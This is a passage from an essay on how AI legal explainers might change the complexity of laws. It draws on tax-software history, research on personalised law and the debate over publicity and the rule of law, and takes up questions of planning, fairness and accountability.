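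The last column is also roughly the most that a sole provider could charge. Lawmakers might enact complex rules that produce better results overall, and the provider could then take nearly all of the gain. Families who could not pay would be worse off than under simple rules. Competition would lower the price, but not if every explainer ran on a model from the same company and that company raised its fees. A free public explainer would solve the problem of price, but families would then depend on the state to explain its own rules.

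### Teaching, safe defaults and a simple core

Developers could design explainers to teach. Bastani and colleagues' results suggest that hints protect learning better than answers do, and Anthropic points to existing learning modes in Claude Code and ChatGPT. A family needs to understand only enough benefit law to know when to ask again. An explainer could teach that by occasionally asking the parent to predict a result, as in the earlier question about a raise to $25 an hour.

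Many people would skip the lesson. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, in one study despite explicit warnings. An explainer could withhold answers until its users had tried, but that would give its provider more power over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Pettit's example of Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at 24 hours' notice. Bob does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions. Similarly, a parent could choose a teaching mode in advance and set the conditions for leaving it.

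Professionals could practise without the explainer. Benefits offices, for example, might set aside days for caseworkers to decide sample claims by hand. But this may not be enough. The Polish centres switched AI on or off by date, so after its introduction the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it. If AI caused the decline, regular unaided work did not prevent it. Neither teaching nor practice can help with rules that humans cannot learn.

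Safe defaults would protect people who have no explainer, whatever the reason. Lawmakers could let the family choose to keep a flat share of any extra pay, with no other effect on its tax, benefits or childcare. At 30%, the family would keep $60 from ten extra hours, twice the $30 it keeps under the full rules, and the parent could work that out unaided. But families would then use the default to get round the childcare limit, which lawmakers set to save places for the poorest. A default generous enough to live on can therefore defeat the purpose of the complex rule. At 15%, the default would leave the family no better off than the full rules at seven, ten or fifteen hours, but a parent who used it at seven hours would keep $21 instead of $70. Suspending deadlines and penalties while an explainer is out of service has a much smaller downside, though it helps people more with filling in forms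 than with planning.

The most ambitious safeguard is a simple core of rules for daily life. Yudkowsky's limit of what one person can read in a month would then apply to the core instead of the whole law. That limit may still be too high. Someone who read 20 pages an hour for six hours a day would get through 3,600 pages in 30 days, but few people could remember or apply that much. The core would cover rules that people encounter often or have to apply on the spot, and rules that could lead to the loss of their home, job or liberty. Rules on industrial pollutants or hazardous cargo could be as complex as specialists could manage, or more complex if lawmakers accepted the risk that AI explainers would become necessary there.

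A core only works if people can rely on it. If a rule outside the core could still penalise a family that had followed the core, the family would have to check everything anyway. So the core would have to override the other rules or specify when people need to check them, for instance before accepting more work while receiving subsidised childcare.

This would take away some of the benefits of complexity where most people would notice. Childcare, wages and rent are part of daily life, but lawmakers also draw fine distinctions in these areas to help those in greatest need. To put the childcare subsidy in the core, they would have to pay for more places or accept a cruder limit. They would also have to leave the core unchanged afterwards. Each new exception might help some deserving family, but adding just one a month would produce 120 in ten years.

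## What rule-makers do once everyone has an explainer

A core of simple rules would last only if lawmakers left it alone. Voters complain about rules they cannot cope with, which has given lawmakers a strong reason to keep rules manageable. This limit on how complex lawmakers can make the rules is called the complexity constraint. An explainer that helps people cope with complex rules also loosens the constraint, so lawmakers may then enact rules they would not have risked before. The argument for explainers omits this effect because it treats the complex and simple rules being compared as fixed.

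### How tax software changed American tax law

Something similar may already have happened with tax returns. *Complex Tax Legislation in the TurboTax Era* (Zelenak, 2010) describes how software replaced pencil and paper in the United States, and what Congress did in the meantime. H&R Block, a major tax preparer, used no software for returns until 1990 and had switched completely by 1993.

| Year | All returns prepared by computer | Returns by paid preparers | Returns by taxpayers themselves |
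|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 13% | About 25% | Very few |
| 1997 | 67% | 87% | 45% |
| 2006 | 89% | 98% | 71% |

During the same years, Congress enacted many more phase-outs, which withdraw a tax benefit as income rises. Early ones were easy to work out. The Earned Income Tax Credit of 1975 gave a qualifying worker who earned $4,000 a credit of $400, then reduced it by ten cents for each dollar above $4,000, so that it reached zero at $8,000. Phase-outs remained rare until the 1980s. In 1997 alone, Congress created a child tax credit, two education credits, a deduction for student loan interest and two kinds of savings account, each with its own phase-out. According to the National Taxpayer Advocate, an official at the IRS, phase-outs affected more than 70 million of the 138.4 million individual returns for 2006. Zelenak notes that it is unclear whether this figure includes people whose income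 was too high to get any benefit. If it doesn't, phase-outs affected even more people.

He gives the example of a couple who could earn another $1,000. They know their tax rate is 25%, so they expect to keep $750. But at their income, the child tax credit shrinks as they earn more, so the extra $1,000 also costs them $50 of the credit. They keep $700, as if their tax rate were 30%. If the extra work adds $720 in travel and childcare costs, they lose $20 by doing it. Parents may also choose a private college because they expect a tax credit for the fees, then find out too late that they earn too much to get it.

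The alternative minimum tax (AMT) added more calculation. Taxpayers work out their tax a second time with fewer deductions, and pay the difference if the second figure is higher. Congress introduced a minimum tax in 1969 to stop people with high incomes from avoiding tax, and only 20,000 taxpayers owed it in 1970. By 2001, 1.3 million owed it, and by 2007, 4.1 million did, mainly because Congress had cut the ordinary tax without cutting the AMT. The AMT no longer fell mainly on the very rich. That year, 47.0% of taxpayers with incomes between $200,000 and $500,000 owed it, compared with 37.3% of those with more than $1 million.

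Zelenak thinks the complexity constraint would once have been an obstacle. Taxpayers would have protested about the calculations if they did their own returns, or about the fee if they paid a preparer. Even preparers, who get more business when tax is complicated, might have objected if they couldn't hire enough capable staff. Software removed all three objections. It does little to help people keep records or enter data, so the constraint still applies to those burdens, but once the data are entered, a computer can apply hundreds of tax rates as easily as three.

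The result, in his view, was a "black box" that produces a tax bill in a way taxpayers do not understand. They cannot judge whether the process is fair, and they cannot plan. A taxpayer who does not know until the end of the year whether the AMT applies doesn't know how much a gift to charity will cost or an extra day's work will earn after tax. Lawmakers lose too, because a tax credit meant to encourage something fails if people can't tell whether they will get it.

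An explainer could do better than this software. If the couple asked one in March, it could tell them they would keep $700, and they could decide with the right figure. It might also strengthen the complexity constraint by showing people what a phase-out costs them. Zelenak notes that TurboTax keeps a running total of what the user owes, and that users subject to the AMT can find it disturbing to enter a deduction of tens of thousands of dollars and see the total hardly move. An explainer could tell them why, and millions of annoyed users might pressure Congress. But most people would learn the reason only if they asked why their bill was so high, and a couple who already had the right figure would have less reason to ask than a couple doing the AMT forms by hand.

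### Did software cause the complexity?

Zelenak says it would probably be impossible to prove that tax software led Congress to make tax law more complex, since Congress might have decided for other reasons that a fair tax needed more phase-outs. He bases his argument on the timing and on the simplicity of the explanation that Congress stopped limiting complexity once it no longer had to.

The timing fits only roughly. Congress enacted important phase-outs in 1986, when computers prepared about one return in eight. It enacted fewer after 1997, although software kept spreading, and in 2001 it voted to repeal two prominent ones, effective several years later. The AMT spread because of tax cuts, which Congress might have passed even without the software.

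A writer for the Tax Policy Center, a research group, once asked a congressional staffer why people would put up with an especially complex measure that a committee had just approved. "Turbo Tax," the staffer replied with a smile. The writer's post also cites research by the economist Amy Finkelstein, who found that tolls were up to 40% higher on roads with electronic collection, because drivers didn't notice what they were paying. Her result concerns the size of a charge, not the complexity of the rules, but it supports a step in Zelenak's argument, that politicians ask for more when technology makes paying less noticeable.

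He also looked for good tax rules that only software makes practical, the kind premise 4 would lead one to expect. One candidate was a tax rate that changes with every dollar of income. Economists who calculate ideal tax systems often recommend something like this, but find it only slightly better than a few brackets or a single rate, even before counting the confusion it would cause. The other was to let married couples file separately whenever that saved them money. Software can easily prepare and compare the joint return and the two separate ones, but two couples with the same total income would then pay different amounts, which defeats the purpose of taxing couples jointly.

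His best example of technology improving a rule is a smaller one. The IRS used to let people calculate interest by the Rule of 78s, an inaccurate shortcut. It stopped allowing this, with a narrow exception, in 1983, a year after Hewlett-Packard began selling a cheap financial calculator. People had to do a harder calculation, but the principle behind it was no harder to understand.

### American tax law since then

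Congress has since both added and removed complexity. The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 protected people from the AMT and raised the standard deduction, a fixed amount that people can subtract from their income instead of listing their expenses. Tax Foundation (2025) credits the law with lowering the cost of tax compliance. Congress passed it even though tax software had become nearly universal. Another post for the Tax Policy Center reports that 92% of filers already used a program or a paid preparer in 2009. So rules don't inevitably become more complex when people have help with them.

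In July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act made the 2017 tax provisions for individuals permanent (Brookings 2026). For 2026, a married couple can deduct $32,200 without itemizing, according to the IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill provisions*. But the act also introduced temporary deductions for tips, overtime pay and older taxpayers, and a deduction for car loan interest. Tax Foundation concludes that the act added more provisions to the individual income tax than it removed, not counting the 2017 provisions it extended. In *What Will The Tax Provisions Of The Big Budget Bill Really Do?*, the Tax Policy Center objects that people with the same income will now pay different amounts of tax depending on whether they earn it in tips or salary.

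The overtime deduction has many conditions to check. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from Rep. Cloud's office, it covers only overtime as federal law defines it, and only the extra half of the hourly rate. Someone who normally earns $20 an hour and gets $30 for overtime can deduct $10 for each overtime hour, up to $12,500 a year. The deduction phases out once income exceeds $150,000, and it expires after 2028. An explainer can handle all these conditions, but it can't tell a worker deciding in 2026 whether to take a job with plenty of overtime if Congress will renew the deduction.

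### When AI makes rules cheaper to follow and to write

Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, predicts that AI will do for regulation what software did for tax returns. Companies could give AI most of the work of reading rules, keeping records and writing reports, and compliance would cost almost nothing. Ohm welcomes this partly because opponents of a regulation could no longer object to the paperwork. But he warns that lawmakers might then write laws "beyond human comprehension", and asks them to keep regulation at a human scale.

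Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, turns this warning into a prediction about lawmakers. The title refers to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Chang argues that the cost of compliance has restrained regulators, and that they may regulate more once AI lowers it. His example is American clean air law. As pollution-control equipment became cheaper and better, regulators covered more pollutants and tightened their standards, and the 1990 amendments ran to 328 pages.

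That history shows that regulators respond to falling costs, but they may have been right to. If filters become cheaper, a stricter limit on smoke is better value, and Kaplow's model also favours finer distinctions when people can learn about them cheaply. The costs that fell were also mostly those of reducing pollution rather than of understanding the law, two kinds of cost that Ohm distinguishes. An AI assistant can write a factory's reports for almost nothing, but the factory still has to buy the filter, and its owners will still object to expensive duties. Cheap explanation therefore loosens the limit on how intricate rules can be more than the limit on how burdensome they can be. A legislature that can't risk offending a large group with one plain duty may find it easier to pass many small ones with exceptions.

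Chang also expects complex rules to be hard to repeal. Agencies resist changes that would reduce their authority, and established firms that have already paid for compliance gain from rules that keep out new competitors. The second reason is hard to reconcile with his main argument, because rules that cost almost nothing to comply with would keep out few competitors.

Companies that sell explainers may have a stronger interest in complexity. Nobody pays for help with a rule that they can apply unaided, and the tax preparers in Zelenak's account at least had to worry about finding staff, whereas an AI company can serve a million more users without hiring a million more advisers. Zelenak mentions the preparers' interest only in passing and gives no evidence that software firms acted on theirs. A company that supplied explainers to families and drafting tools to legislators would be better placed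 to act on it. Some people in American politics already worry that AI companies might influence drafting tools to suit their own policy interests, according to McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*

The work of drafting also limits how complex laws can be. Sanders and Schneier (2025) argue in *AI Will Write Complex Laws* that AI will remove this limit just when American legislators have more reason to want detail. A legislature that distrusts the president has an incentive to specify everything and leave officials little discretion. One study they cite found that major laws passed under divided government were 65% more complex than similar laws passed when one party controlled both branches. In 2024, the Supreme Court ended the doctrine that let agencies fill gaps in statutes, which gives Congress another reason to fill them itself. Lobbyists also ask for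 exceptions, and for many at once because Congress passes so few bills.

AI can write competently about crop machinery and street lighting on the same afternoon while keeping track of thousands of pages. According to Sanders and Schneier, an AI tool could have an effect similar to adding several staff to a legislator's office, at far lower cost. Their account concerns how drafters' limited time restrains complexity, while Chang's concerns how voters' complaints do. Voters would soon complain if AI drafted laws but citizens still had to read them unaided. If everyone had an explainer but only people drafted laws, the drafters would run out of time. With AI on both sides, neither limit would restrain complexity.

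Detailed legislation can make officials easier to predict, since an exact limit leaves them less room to decide. But Abramowicz suggests in *Law's Cost Disease* that if legal work became cheap enough, lawmakers could instead replace some precise rules with flexible standards and let courts fit the result to each case. That would make planning harder, because an explainer can only estimate how a court will apply a standard.

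Abramowicz gives another example of lawmakers depending on high costs without saying so. American criminal law threatens long sentences partly to persuade defendants to plead guilty, because trials are expensive. If AI made prosecution cheaper and the sentences stayed the same, prosecutors could obtain longer prison terms than legislatures intended. Lawmakers may therefore need to revise old rules once AI changes the cost of using them, and people would have to plan around each revision.

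### When precedents change faster

Courts also make rules, but only when somebody brings a case. *Hyperlaw* (Thompson 2026), an economist's account of how AI may affect litigation, predicts that cheaper lawyers will send more disputes to trial. In one example, Quincy buys a used van from Genevieve and it breaks down. Each compares a settlement with what they expect from a trial, including the cost of a lawyer.

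Suppose Quincy claims $10,000 from Genevieve. He thinks he has a 70% chance of winning, and she thinks he has a 40% chance. If a trial costs each of them $3,000, he would accept anything above $4,000 and she would pay up to $7,000, so they can settle. If AI reduces the cost to $1,000 each, he wants at least $6,000 and she will pay at most $5,000, so they go to court. In this example, they can't settle once a trial costs each side less than $1,500.

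More trials give judges more chances to change precedents. Thompson expects the law to change fastest where people have no contract with each other, as after a road accident. Where people do have a contract, AI can also help them write a fuller one and avoid the dispute, so the overall effect is uncertain. His reasoning may extend to public benefits, since a family cannot negotiate a contract with the benefits office but could use an explainer to appeal.

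Faster legal change has benefits. Courts took decades to adapt accident law to railways, and Thompson thinks they might adapt it to driverless cars within ten years. A court that rules on an unsettled question also makes the law easier to predict, if later courts follow the ruling. But Thompson warns that investors, like Madison's merchants, may hold back if they cannot tell which rules will govern their returns.

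The risk grows with the length of the plan. Suppose a four-year plan depends on five precedents, and each has a 1% chance of being overturned each year. The chance that all five survive is about 82%. If the yearly risk rises to 3%, that chance falls to about 54%. The explainer may describe today's law perfectly in both cases. Judges who saw their role as keeping the law predictable would have to refuse many more requests to improve it.

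Thompson himself thinks this may not happen, because overloaded courts might raise their fees or make it harder to bring a case. That would slow the law down again by taking away some of the access to justice that AI had provided.

### When every planner finds the same gap

Planners give rule-makers another reason to change rules. In the earlier example, a family loses a childcare subsidy of $70 a week once a parent's extra pay exceeds $150 a week. If the rule counts weekly pay but not bonuses, a parent who works ten extra hours a week for $200 could ask the employer to pay $150 each week and the remaining $2,600 as a bonus at the end of the year. The family would keep the subsidy, worth $3,640 a year.

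If 100 families discover this, the office loses $364,000 a year and may not respond. If every family has a planner and 10,000 of them do it, the office loses $36.4 million. It will probably start counting bonuses, averaged over the year. Then a parent who earns $140 a week from only seven extra hours and gets an ordinary $600 bonus will average $151.54 a week and lose the subsidy, even though they weren't trying to get around the rule. Lawmakers might make an exception for customary bonuses, but they would have to define "customary", and families would use their planners to look for ways to meet the definition.

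Epstein's supporters described this spiral before AI existed. Good planners could speed it up, because news of a gap that accountants once took years to spread among their clients would reach everyone in a week. The gaps would also be worth less, since a plan that everybody follows won't work for long. A family that moved house to use a gap might lose the benefit soon after the move.

Lawmakers could break the spiral with a one-sentence ban on any arrangement whose main purpose is to keep the subsidy. The ban would cover even gaps that nobody had found yet. But a parent who chose seven hours instead of ten to stay under the limit might also fall under it, and would have to guess how an official would interpret it.

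A better use of planners would be to test a bill before it became law. A legislature could use several of them to look for ways round the draft, then close the gaps before families built plans on them. Sanders and Schneier observe that tools for analysing legislation can find loopholes but can also create them for private interests, as lobbyists do now. A late amendment could add such a loophole, so the legislature would have to test the final text.

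### When some planners are better than others

Even if everyone has an explainer, some people's may be better than others'. This matters more when one person's gain is another's loss. A better explainer for one family does not make its neighbour's tax forecast any less accurate. But Curl and colleagues point out that the value of legal work is often relative, because what matters in a lawsuit is whether your lawyer is better than your opponent's. They therefore expect each side to do more legal work as it gets cheaper.

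Their example is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side has to hand over relevant documents. Computers made documents easier to search but also produced many more of them, and lawyers could put pressure on opponents by requesting too many documents or by handing over too many. An association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties exchanged over 1,000 pages for every page that reached the trial. Curl and colleagues admit that evidence on the effect of digitisation is limited, and that some legal work, such as planning an estate, is not a contest and could become cheaper.

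Public benefits can become a contest when they are scarce. If a town has 100 subsidised childcare places for 300 eligible families and awards them by a score for need, a family gains by presenting its circumstances better than others do. When only a few families have good planners, those families get more than their share. When all 300 have equally good ones, the town still has only 100 places to give, but every family has filled in a longer form. With a lottery among eligible families, planners could only help families show that they are eligible, but the lottery would also ignore differences in need.

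People may not know that their planner is the weaker one. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models bought and sold goods on behalf of the company's employees. The experiment ran for a week in December 2025 and gave 69 employees $100 each to spend, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, then handled all the bargaining.

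Some employees had the stronger model, Opus, and others had the weaker Haiku. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that sellers with Opus earned $2.68 more per item on average, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The 186 deals totaled just over $4,000, or about $22 each, so these differences were more than a tenth of the average price. Opus also completed about two more deals per person. The people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage.

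This was one week of trading small items among colleagues at one company who had chosen to take part, and no public rules were involved. But people have more to judge the result by when they bargain over a used item than when they get a legal plan, because they can see the price and know roughly what they would have paid. A family whose planner missed the bonus arrangement would see only a plan that looked reasonable.

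Chang expects large companies and well-off people to benefit first from legal AI, while people with poor internet access, little English or no lawyer may fall further behind in relative terms. Complex rules make this gap matter more. If every child had a free childcare place, a parent with the best planner would get no more from the rule than a parent with none. As lawmakers add conditions to help the neediest families, a family's result depends more on the quality of its planner, and those families are unlikely to have the best one.

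### Using AI to simplify the law

Lawmakers could use the same tools to make law shorter. In July 2025, Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, ordered all state agencies to use AI from Vulcan Technologies, aiming to cut regulation by a third. McQue reports that the AI scans regulations and guidance for ways to streamline them. Ohio has used an AI tool to revise its administrative law since 2020, according to Sanders and Schneier. They add that AI can catch inconsistent wording, such as a list of disasters that is missing an item in one of the places it appears. Such slips can be serious. In 2015, a mistake in four words nearly brought down the Affordable Care Act, which more than 7 million Americans depended on for health care.

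The one-third cut is Virginia's target, not a result, and how much it would help depends on what the state removes. If the state deleted 300 pages of repetition from its childcare rules, officials would have less to read, but a parent whose pay rose would still face the same income limit. Abolishing that limit might shorten the rules by only a paragraph, but parents would need less help with them. AI can find the repetition, and removing it is uncontroversial. Whether to abolish the limit is a decision someone has to make, and some families would lose if it were abolished.

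Zelenak's evidence suggests that better information alone won't persuade lawmakers to simplify the law. In 1998, Congress required the head of the IRS to report every year on the sources of complexity in tax law, and required its own staff to analyse the complexity of major tax bills. The IRS filed one report, in 2000, which named the alternative minimum tax (AMT) as a leading problem. The next year, the staff warned that a proposed tax cut would subject 18 million more returns to the AMT by 2010, but Congress passed it. As of 2010, the IRS had filed no further reports, and Zelenak found no sign in the public record that anyone in Congress had complained.

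He therefore asks Congress to restrain itself by presuming that a rule with difficult calculations is bad if it applies to many people, even when software can do the calculations. His test is whether someone with basic arithmetic skills, a calculator and no unusual income could easily prepare their own return by hand. The test is meant to keep taxes understandable, and he doesn't expect anyone to go back to preparing returns by hand.

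Zelenak also explains how lawmakers could give up phase-outs without spending more. Suppose 100 families with modest incomes and 100 with high incomes would claim a $1,000 credit for adopting a child. With a phase-out that excludes the high-income families, the credit costs $100,000. Congress could instead give it to all 200 families, for $200,000, and raise $100,000 by charging each of 1,000 high-income taxpayers another $100. The net cost is the same, but nobody has to work out whether they qualify. High-income taxpayers who adopt end up $900 better off, and the rest pay $100 more.

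This weakens premise 4, because a simple benefit and an open tax increase can sometimes achieve the same result as a complicated benefit. The childcare limit is a harder case, since extra taxes on richer families would not by themselves produce more nurseries. Zelenak also concedes that a phase-out may be the best available choice if Congress refuses to raise tax rates openly. Some phase-outs exist to raise taxes where voters won't notice.

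Explainers could support self-restraint if legislatures used them to measure it. Before passing a bill, a legislature could ask a sample of ordinary people to predict, without help, how it would affect them, and publish the share who got it right. That share would be a better measure than a page count. But the reports of 1998 failed because Congress could ignore them, and it could ignore this figure too.

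### Would a superintelligent rule-maker do better?

Yudkowsky's superintelligence would be free of many of the pressures that human legislators face. It would have no elections to win, lobbyists to please or tax increases to hide. It could also test each rule against every plan people might make before issuing the rule, so it would leave fewer gaps to close later.

It would not remove all of them. Zelenak says Congress used two phase-outs to hide tax increases, but enacted many others because it sincerely wanted to direct help to people who needed it. He finds the second kind generally just as harmful, because people can't see how the rules work, whatever the motives behind them. A kind superintelligence would want to direct help even more than Congress does, and would be better able to do it. Every exception would help someone and take almost no effort to draft. If people had explainers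 and no longer needed to understand the rules themselves, the superintelligence might have no reason to stop before each person had their own rule. That is close to the case-by-case help that Yudkowsky wanted stable rules to replace.

It would also keep finding better rules. Suppose it makes rules for 1,000 families, and each year it finds a change that permanently raises their combined income by $50,000 a year. Each change also upsets the plans of 100 families, costing them $800 each, or $80,000 in total. The gains from each change exceed that cost in less than two years, so a rule-maker that looked only at totals would make them all. Over ten years, it would upset 1,000 plans, an average of one per family. It could afford to compensate the families, but if it covered every loss, those that had carefully allowed for changes would be no better off than those that hadn't.

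To avoid this, the superintelligence would have to value people's ability to plan for its own sake, and accept slightly worse rules to protect it. It might announce in advance limits on how long the rules could be and how often they could change. Zelenak asks Congress for the same restraint, which a superintelligence might find easier because no voters would be demanding an exception. But someone about to sign a ten-year lease would need to know that the superintelligence would keep to these limits even in a year when breaking them would do more good.

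## Private explanations and publicly known rules

A tenant who signs a ten-year lease needs her landlord to know the rules as well. If he wrongly believes he can end the lease after five years, he may promise the building to a developer, and she will have to go to court to keep a home she is already legally entitled to. Her own explainer can't prevent this, even if it is accurate. People routinely rely on each other's knowledge of the law, and giving each person a correct explanation separately may not provide that knowledge.

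### What drivers need to know about each other

A rule is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis used the idea in *Convention* (1969) to explain how people coordinate.

Suppose Ann and Ben drive towards a narrow bridge from opposite ends, and the law gives priority to the car going uphill, which is Ann's. If Ann isn't sure Ben knows the rule, she brakes. If she is sure he knows it but suspects he thinks she doesn't, she still has to worry, because he may start across, expecting her to stop. Drivers rarely have to reason like this, because they all learned the same code and know the others did too.

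Ann also needs to be very confident that Ben will wait. If waiting would delay her by 10 seconds and a crash would be as bad for her as losing 100,000 seconds, she should go first only if she is about 99.99% sure he will wait.

Now suppose nobody learns the rule, and each driver's explainer says whether to go or wait. If each explainer is right 99% of the time and they err independently, both drivers will hear "go" at about one meeting in 100. If both used the same explainer, it would sometimes mistakenly tell Ben to go first, but it would also tell Ann to wait, so they wouldn't crash. Drivers therefore want explainers that make the same mistakes, unlike a family checking a repayment demand, which wants an explainer whose mistakes differ from those of the office's explainer.

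A driver with a green light sees only her own signal and doesn't know how the controller sets the timing, but she knows that the cross traffic has a red light. A defender of AI explainers can reply, by analogy, that people don't need common knowledge of the rules, only common knowledge that everyone has an explainer and that the explainers agree. This could work at the bridge if every driver had an explainer, but it would not help a cyclist without a phone.

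### Publicity as a condition of justice

The American philosopher John Rawls made shared knowledge part of his account of justice. In the well-ordered society of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that the others do too. The main institutions satisfy those principles, and people know that they do. Rawls also describes an institution as a public system of rules, in which each participant knows what the rules demand of everyone and knows that the others know it too. He admits that real institutions don't always fit this description. He also allows part of an institution to have rules that only the people in that part know, provided that the rules serve accepted ends and do not harm outsiders.

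Complex law can meet the part of this condition that concerns principles. Anyone can learn and discuss the principle that subsidised childcare should go first to the families who need it most. It is harder to know whether the childcare office follows it. If a place depends on 3,000 facts about each family, every family can learn its own result, but none can tell from that result whether the neediest families are getting places. An explainer could assure the public that they are, but people would then have to trust that the scheme is just. With a single income limit, parents could use what they know of their neighbours to check roughly whether the office follows the principle.

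### Officials and citizens who hear different rules

Some legal theorists doubt that the public should hear everything officials hear. Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, distinguishes conduct rules, which tell the public how to behave, from decision rules, which tell officials how to treat people. Jeremy Bentham had already observed that "Let no man steal" and an order to judges to hang convicted thieves are different laws addressed to different people. Dan-Cohen imagines a condition he calls acoustic separation, in which the public and the officials are in two soundproof chambers and each group hears only its own rules.

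His main example is duress, the defence that someone committed a crime under threat. It seems unfair to punish a person for giving in to pressure that the judge might not have resisted either, but if people know about the defence, they may give in more easily. Acoustic separation removes this conflict by telling the public only that the law forbids the crime, while telling judges to excuse people who acted under duress. Defendants who expected punishment are unlikely to complain about being excused.

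Real societies have no soundproof chambers, but Dan-Cohen thinks partial separation exists wherever a message is more likely to reach one group than the other. Legal Theory Lexicon (2003), an online guide to legal theory, gives another example. Judges could state boldly that ignorance of the law is no excuse, then excuse ignorant defendants in technical language that only lawyers understand.

A candid explainer would weaken this separation. Someone being pressed by a gang to drive a getaway car could ask what would happen if they gave in, and would learn about the defence before deciding. They could better foresee how the law would treat them, but the law might deter fewer crimes.

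An explainer that the government controlled could instead strengthen the separation. Official guidance already keeps some of the law from the public through simplexity, but it generally tells everyone the same thing. Dan-Cohen notes that separation can exist between other groups too, and an explainer could separate each citizen from every other. Suppose a benefits office never pursues overpayments under $50. Its explainer could mention this to families with good records and tell the others only that they must repay whatever they owe. Fuller required officials to act as their published rules declare. The office would no longer be doing so, and although no family would hear anything false, none could discover this from its own conversations.

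Dan-Cohen points out that people might work out hidden decision rules from the pattern of outcomes. To do that, they would have to compare their cases. He concludes that sending different messages to officials and the public is compatible with the rule of law, but denies that this makes it legitimate.

### When the rule itself differs from person to person

Ben-Shahar and Porat (2021), in *Personalized Law*, propose giving people different rules, not just different messages. An algorithm could set a lower speed limit for an inexperienced driver in an unfamiliar city in the rain than for a safe driver on a familiar road in sunshine. According to *Why Personalized Law?* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2022), they think lawmakers could also personalise standards of care, consumer protection, age limits for risky activities and even voting rights.

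Their main defence is that uniform law is already unequal. University of Chicago Law School's *What If We Each Had Our Own Laws?* (2022) gives the example of a $100 parking fine, which hurts a poor driver more than a rich one. Ben-Shahar adds that educated and affluent people benefit disproportionately from universal consumer protections. He also thinks personalised rules could save lives. Preventing 30% of 40,000 annual road deaths would save 12,000 people a year, though he offers the 30% as an illustration, not a forecast.

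Finland bases some traffic fines on the offender's disposable income, which shows that outcomes can vary while the rule stays public. If a fine is 5% of monthly income, someone who earns $2,000 pays $100 and someone who earns $20,000 pays $1,000. Anyone can learn the rule, work out what a neighbour would pay and argue that 3% would be enough. If an algorithm set the fine from 200 facts about each driver, people would have no single figure to argue over. A statute with enough conditions can have the same effect, even if it formally applies to everybody.

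Ben-Shahar and Porat discuss several dangers, including biased data, people who manipulate their data, and the amount of personal information the government would hold. They also recognise that uniform rules help people coordinate. Suppose a builder orders $5,000 of made-to-measure windows as soon as the customer can no longer cancel. If every customer has 14 days to cancel, he orders on day 15. If the period runs from 3 to 30 days depending on the customer's experience and finances, he has to wait the full 30 days or ask for private details. The customer's explainer could send him the date without the details, but he would have to rely on the customer's software for a date he couldn't check.

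A co-author of the legal scholar Karen Yeung objects on Oxford Law Blogs that if everyone had their own law, there would be no law in the sense of a political community's general norms. The only general norm left might be one that gave the machine's commands their force.

Stremitzer (2024) argues in *The Political Economy of Personalized Law* that uniform rules can protect minorities and make injustice easier to detect, while personalised ones weaken social enforcement of rights and legal activism. For example, if the law lets every customer return faulty goods within 30 days and a shop refuses, other people in the queue know the shop is wrong and may say so. If each customer has a different right, the people in the queue can't tell whether the shop is wrong, and a campaign group can't print a single leaflet telling everyone what they are entitled to.

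Mayson adds that people may lose the communal experience of complying with shared rules, and that rules driven by big data may affect racial groups differently. Ben-Shahar would address the worry about bias by using more facts about each person, so that no single characteristic has much influence. But the more facts an algorithm uses, the harder it may be for the public to see which ones disadvantaged someone.

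Scholars also disagree about what personalised law is for. Ben-Shahar and Porat present it as a precise tool for whatever goal lawmakers have, but Eidenmueller (2022), in *Why Personalized Law?*, finds this unconvincing and thinks personalised law fits best with utilitarianism. Klass (2022), in *Tailoring ex Machina*, argues that lawmakers can't simply hand an algorithm a finished goal, because they revise and sometimes abandon their goals as they consider how to achieve them. Coglianese replies to critics that personalised law only has to be better than today's imperfect rules. That is a reasonable test of the results, but personalised law could meet it and still leave citizens unable to recognise when a shop or an office was treating someone else unlawfully.

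### Speaking up through an explainer

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a complex, proprietary model to identify poorly performing teachers. The city fired some teachers partly because of the model's results, and they could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how officials could justify evaluating people by a measure they couldn't explain. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that they could not, because people have a right to explanations from institutions that they cannot avoid and that seriously affect their prospects.

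The right protects what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. This includes being able to tell rule-makers about one's interests and values, adjust one's behaviour to the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. She argues that planning depends on accountability, because long-term plans are rational only for people who are reasonably confident that they can correct mistakes.

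Vredenburgh thinks that people need different explanations for different purposes. To plan, they need to know what generally brings about the result they want. To contest a decision or influence a rule, they need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. Kyle Behm's case shows that evidence of unfair treatment may not be enough for someone to contest a decision. Several employers rejected him for low-skilled jobs he was qualified for, and a friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh doubts that most people in Behm's position would have recognised it and complained without such a father.

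An explainer could do for everyone what Behm's father did for him. Vredenburgh doesn't expect people to study every institution that affects them, and she wants them to have free access to experts and advocates. She accepts that some of these could be AI systems where an institution distributes benefits, but sees a stronger case for human experts where it imposes harms. For high-stakes harms and entitlements, the right she defends also rules out opaque procedures that give people no opportunity to understand how to comply. Her argument does not settle whether access to an explainer counts as such an opportunity, which is the crucial question for rules that no human could learn.

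Suppose the family in the earlier example lets its explainer contest the demand for $900. The explainer finds that the office counted a holiday payment as regular earnings, writes the appeal and wins. It can correct the mistake this way only if the office has disclosed which rule it applied and why, because an explainer's guess about the reasons can't replace the office's own account.

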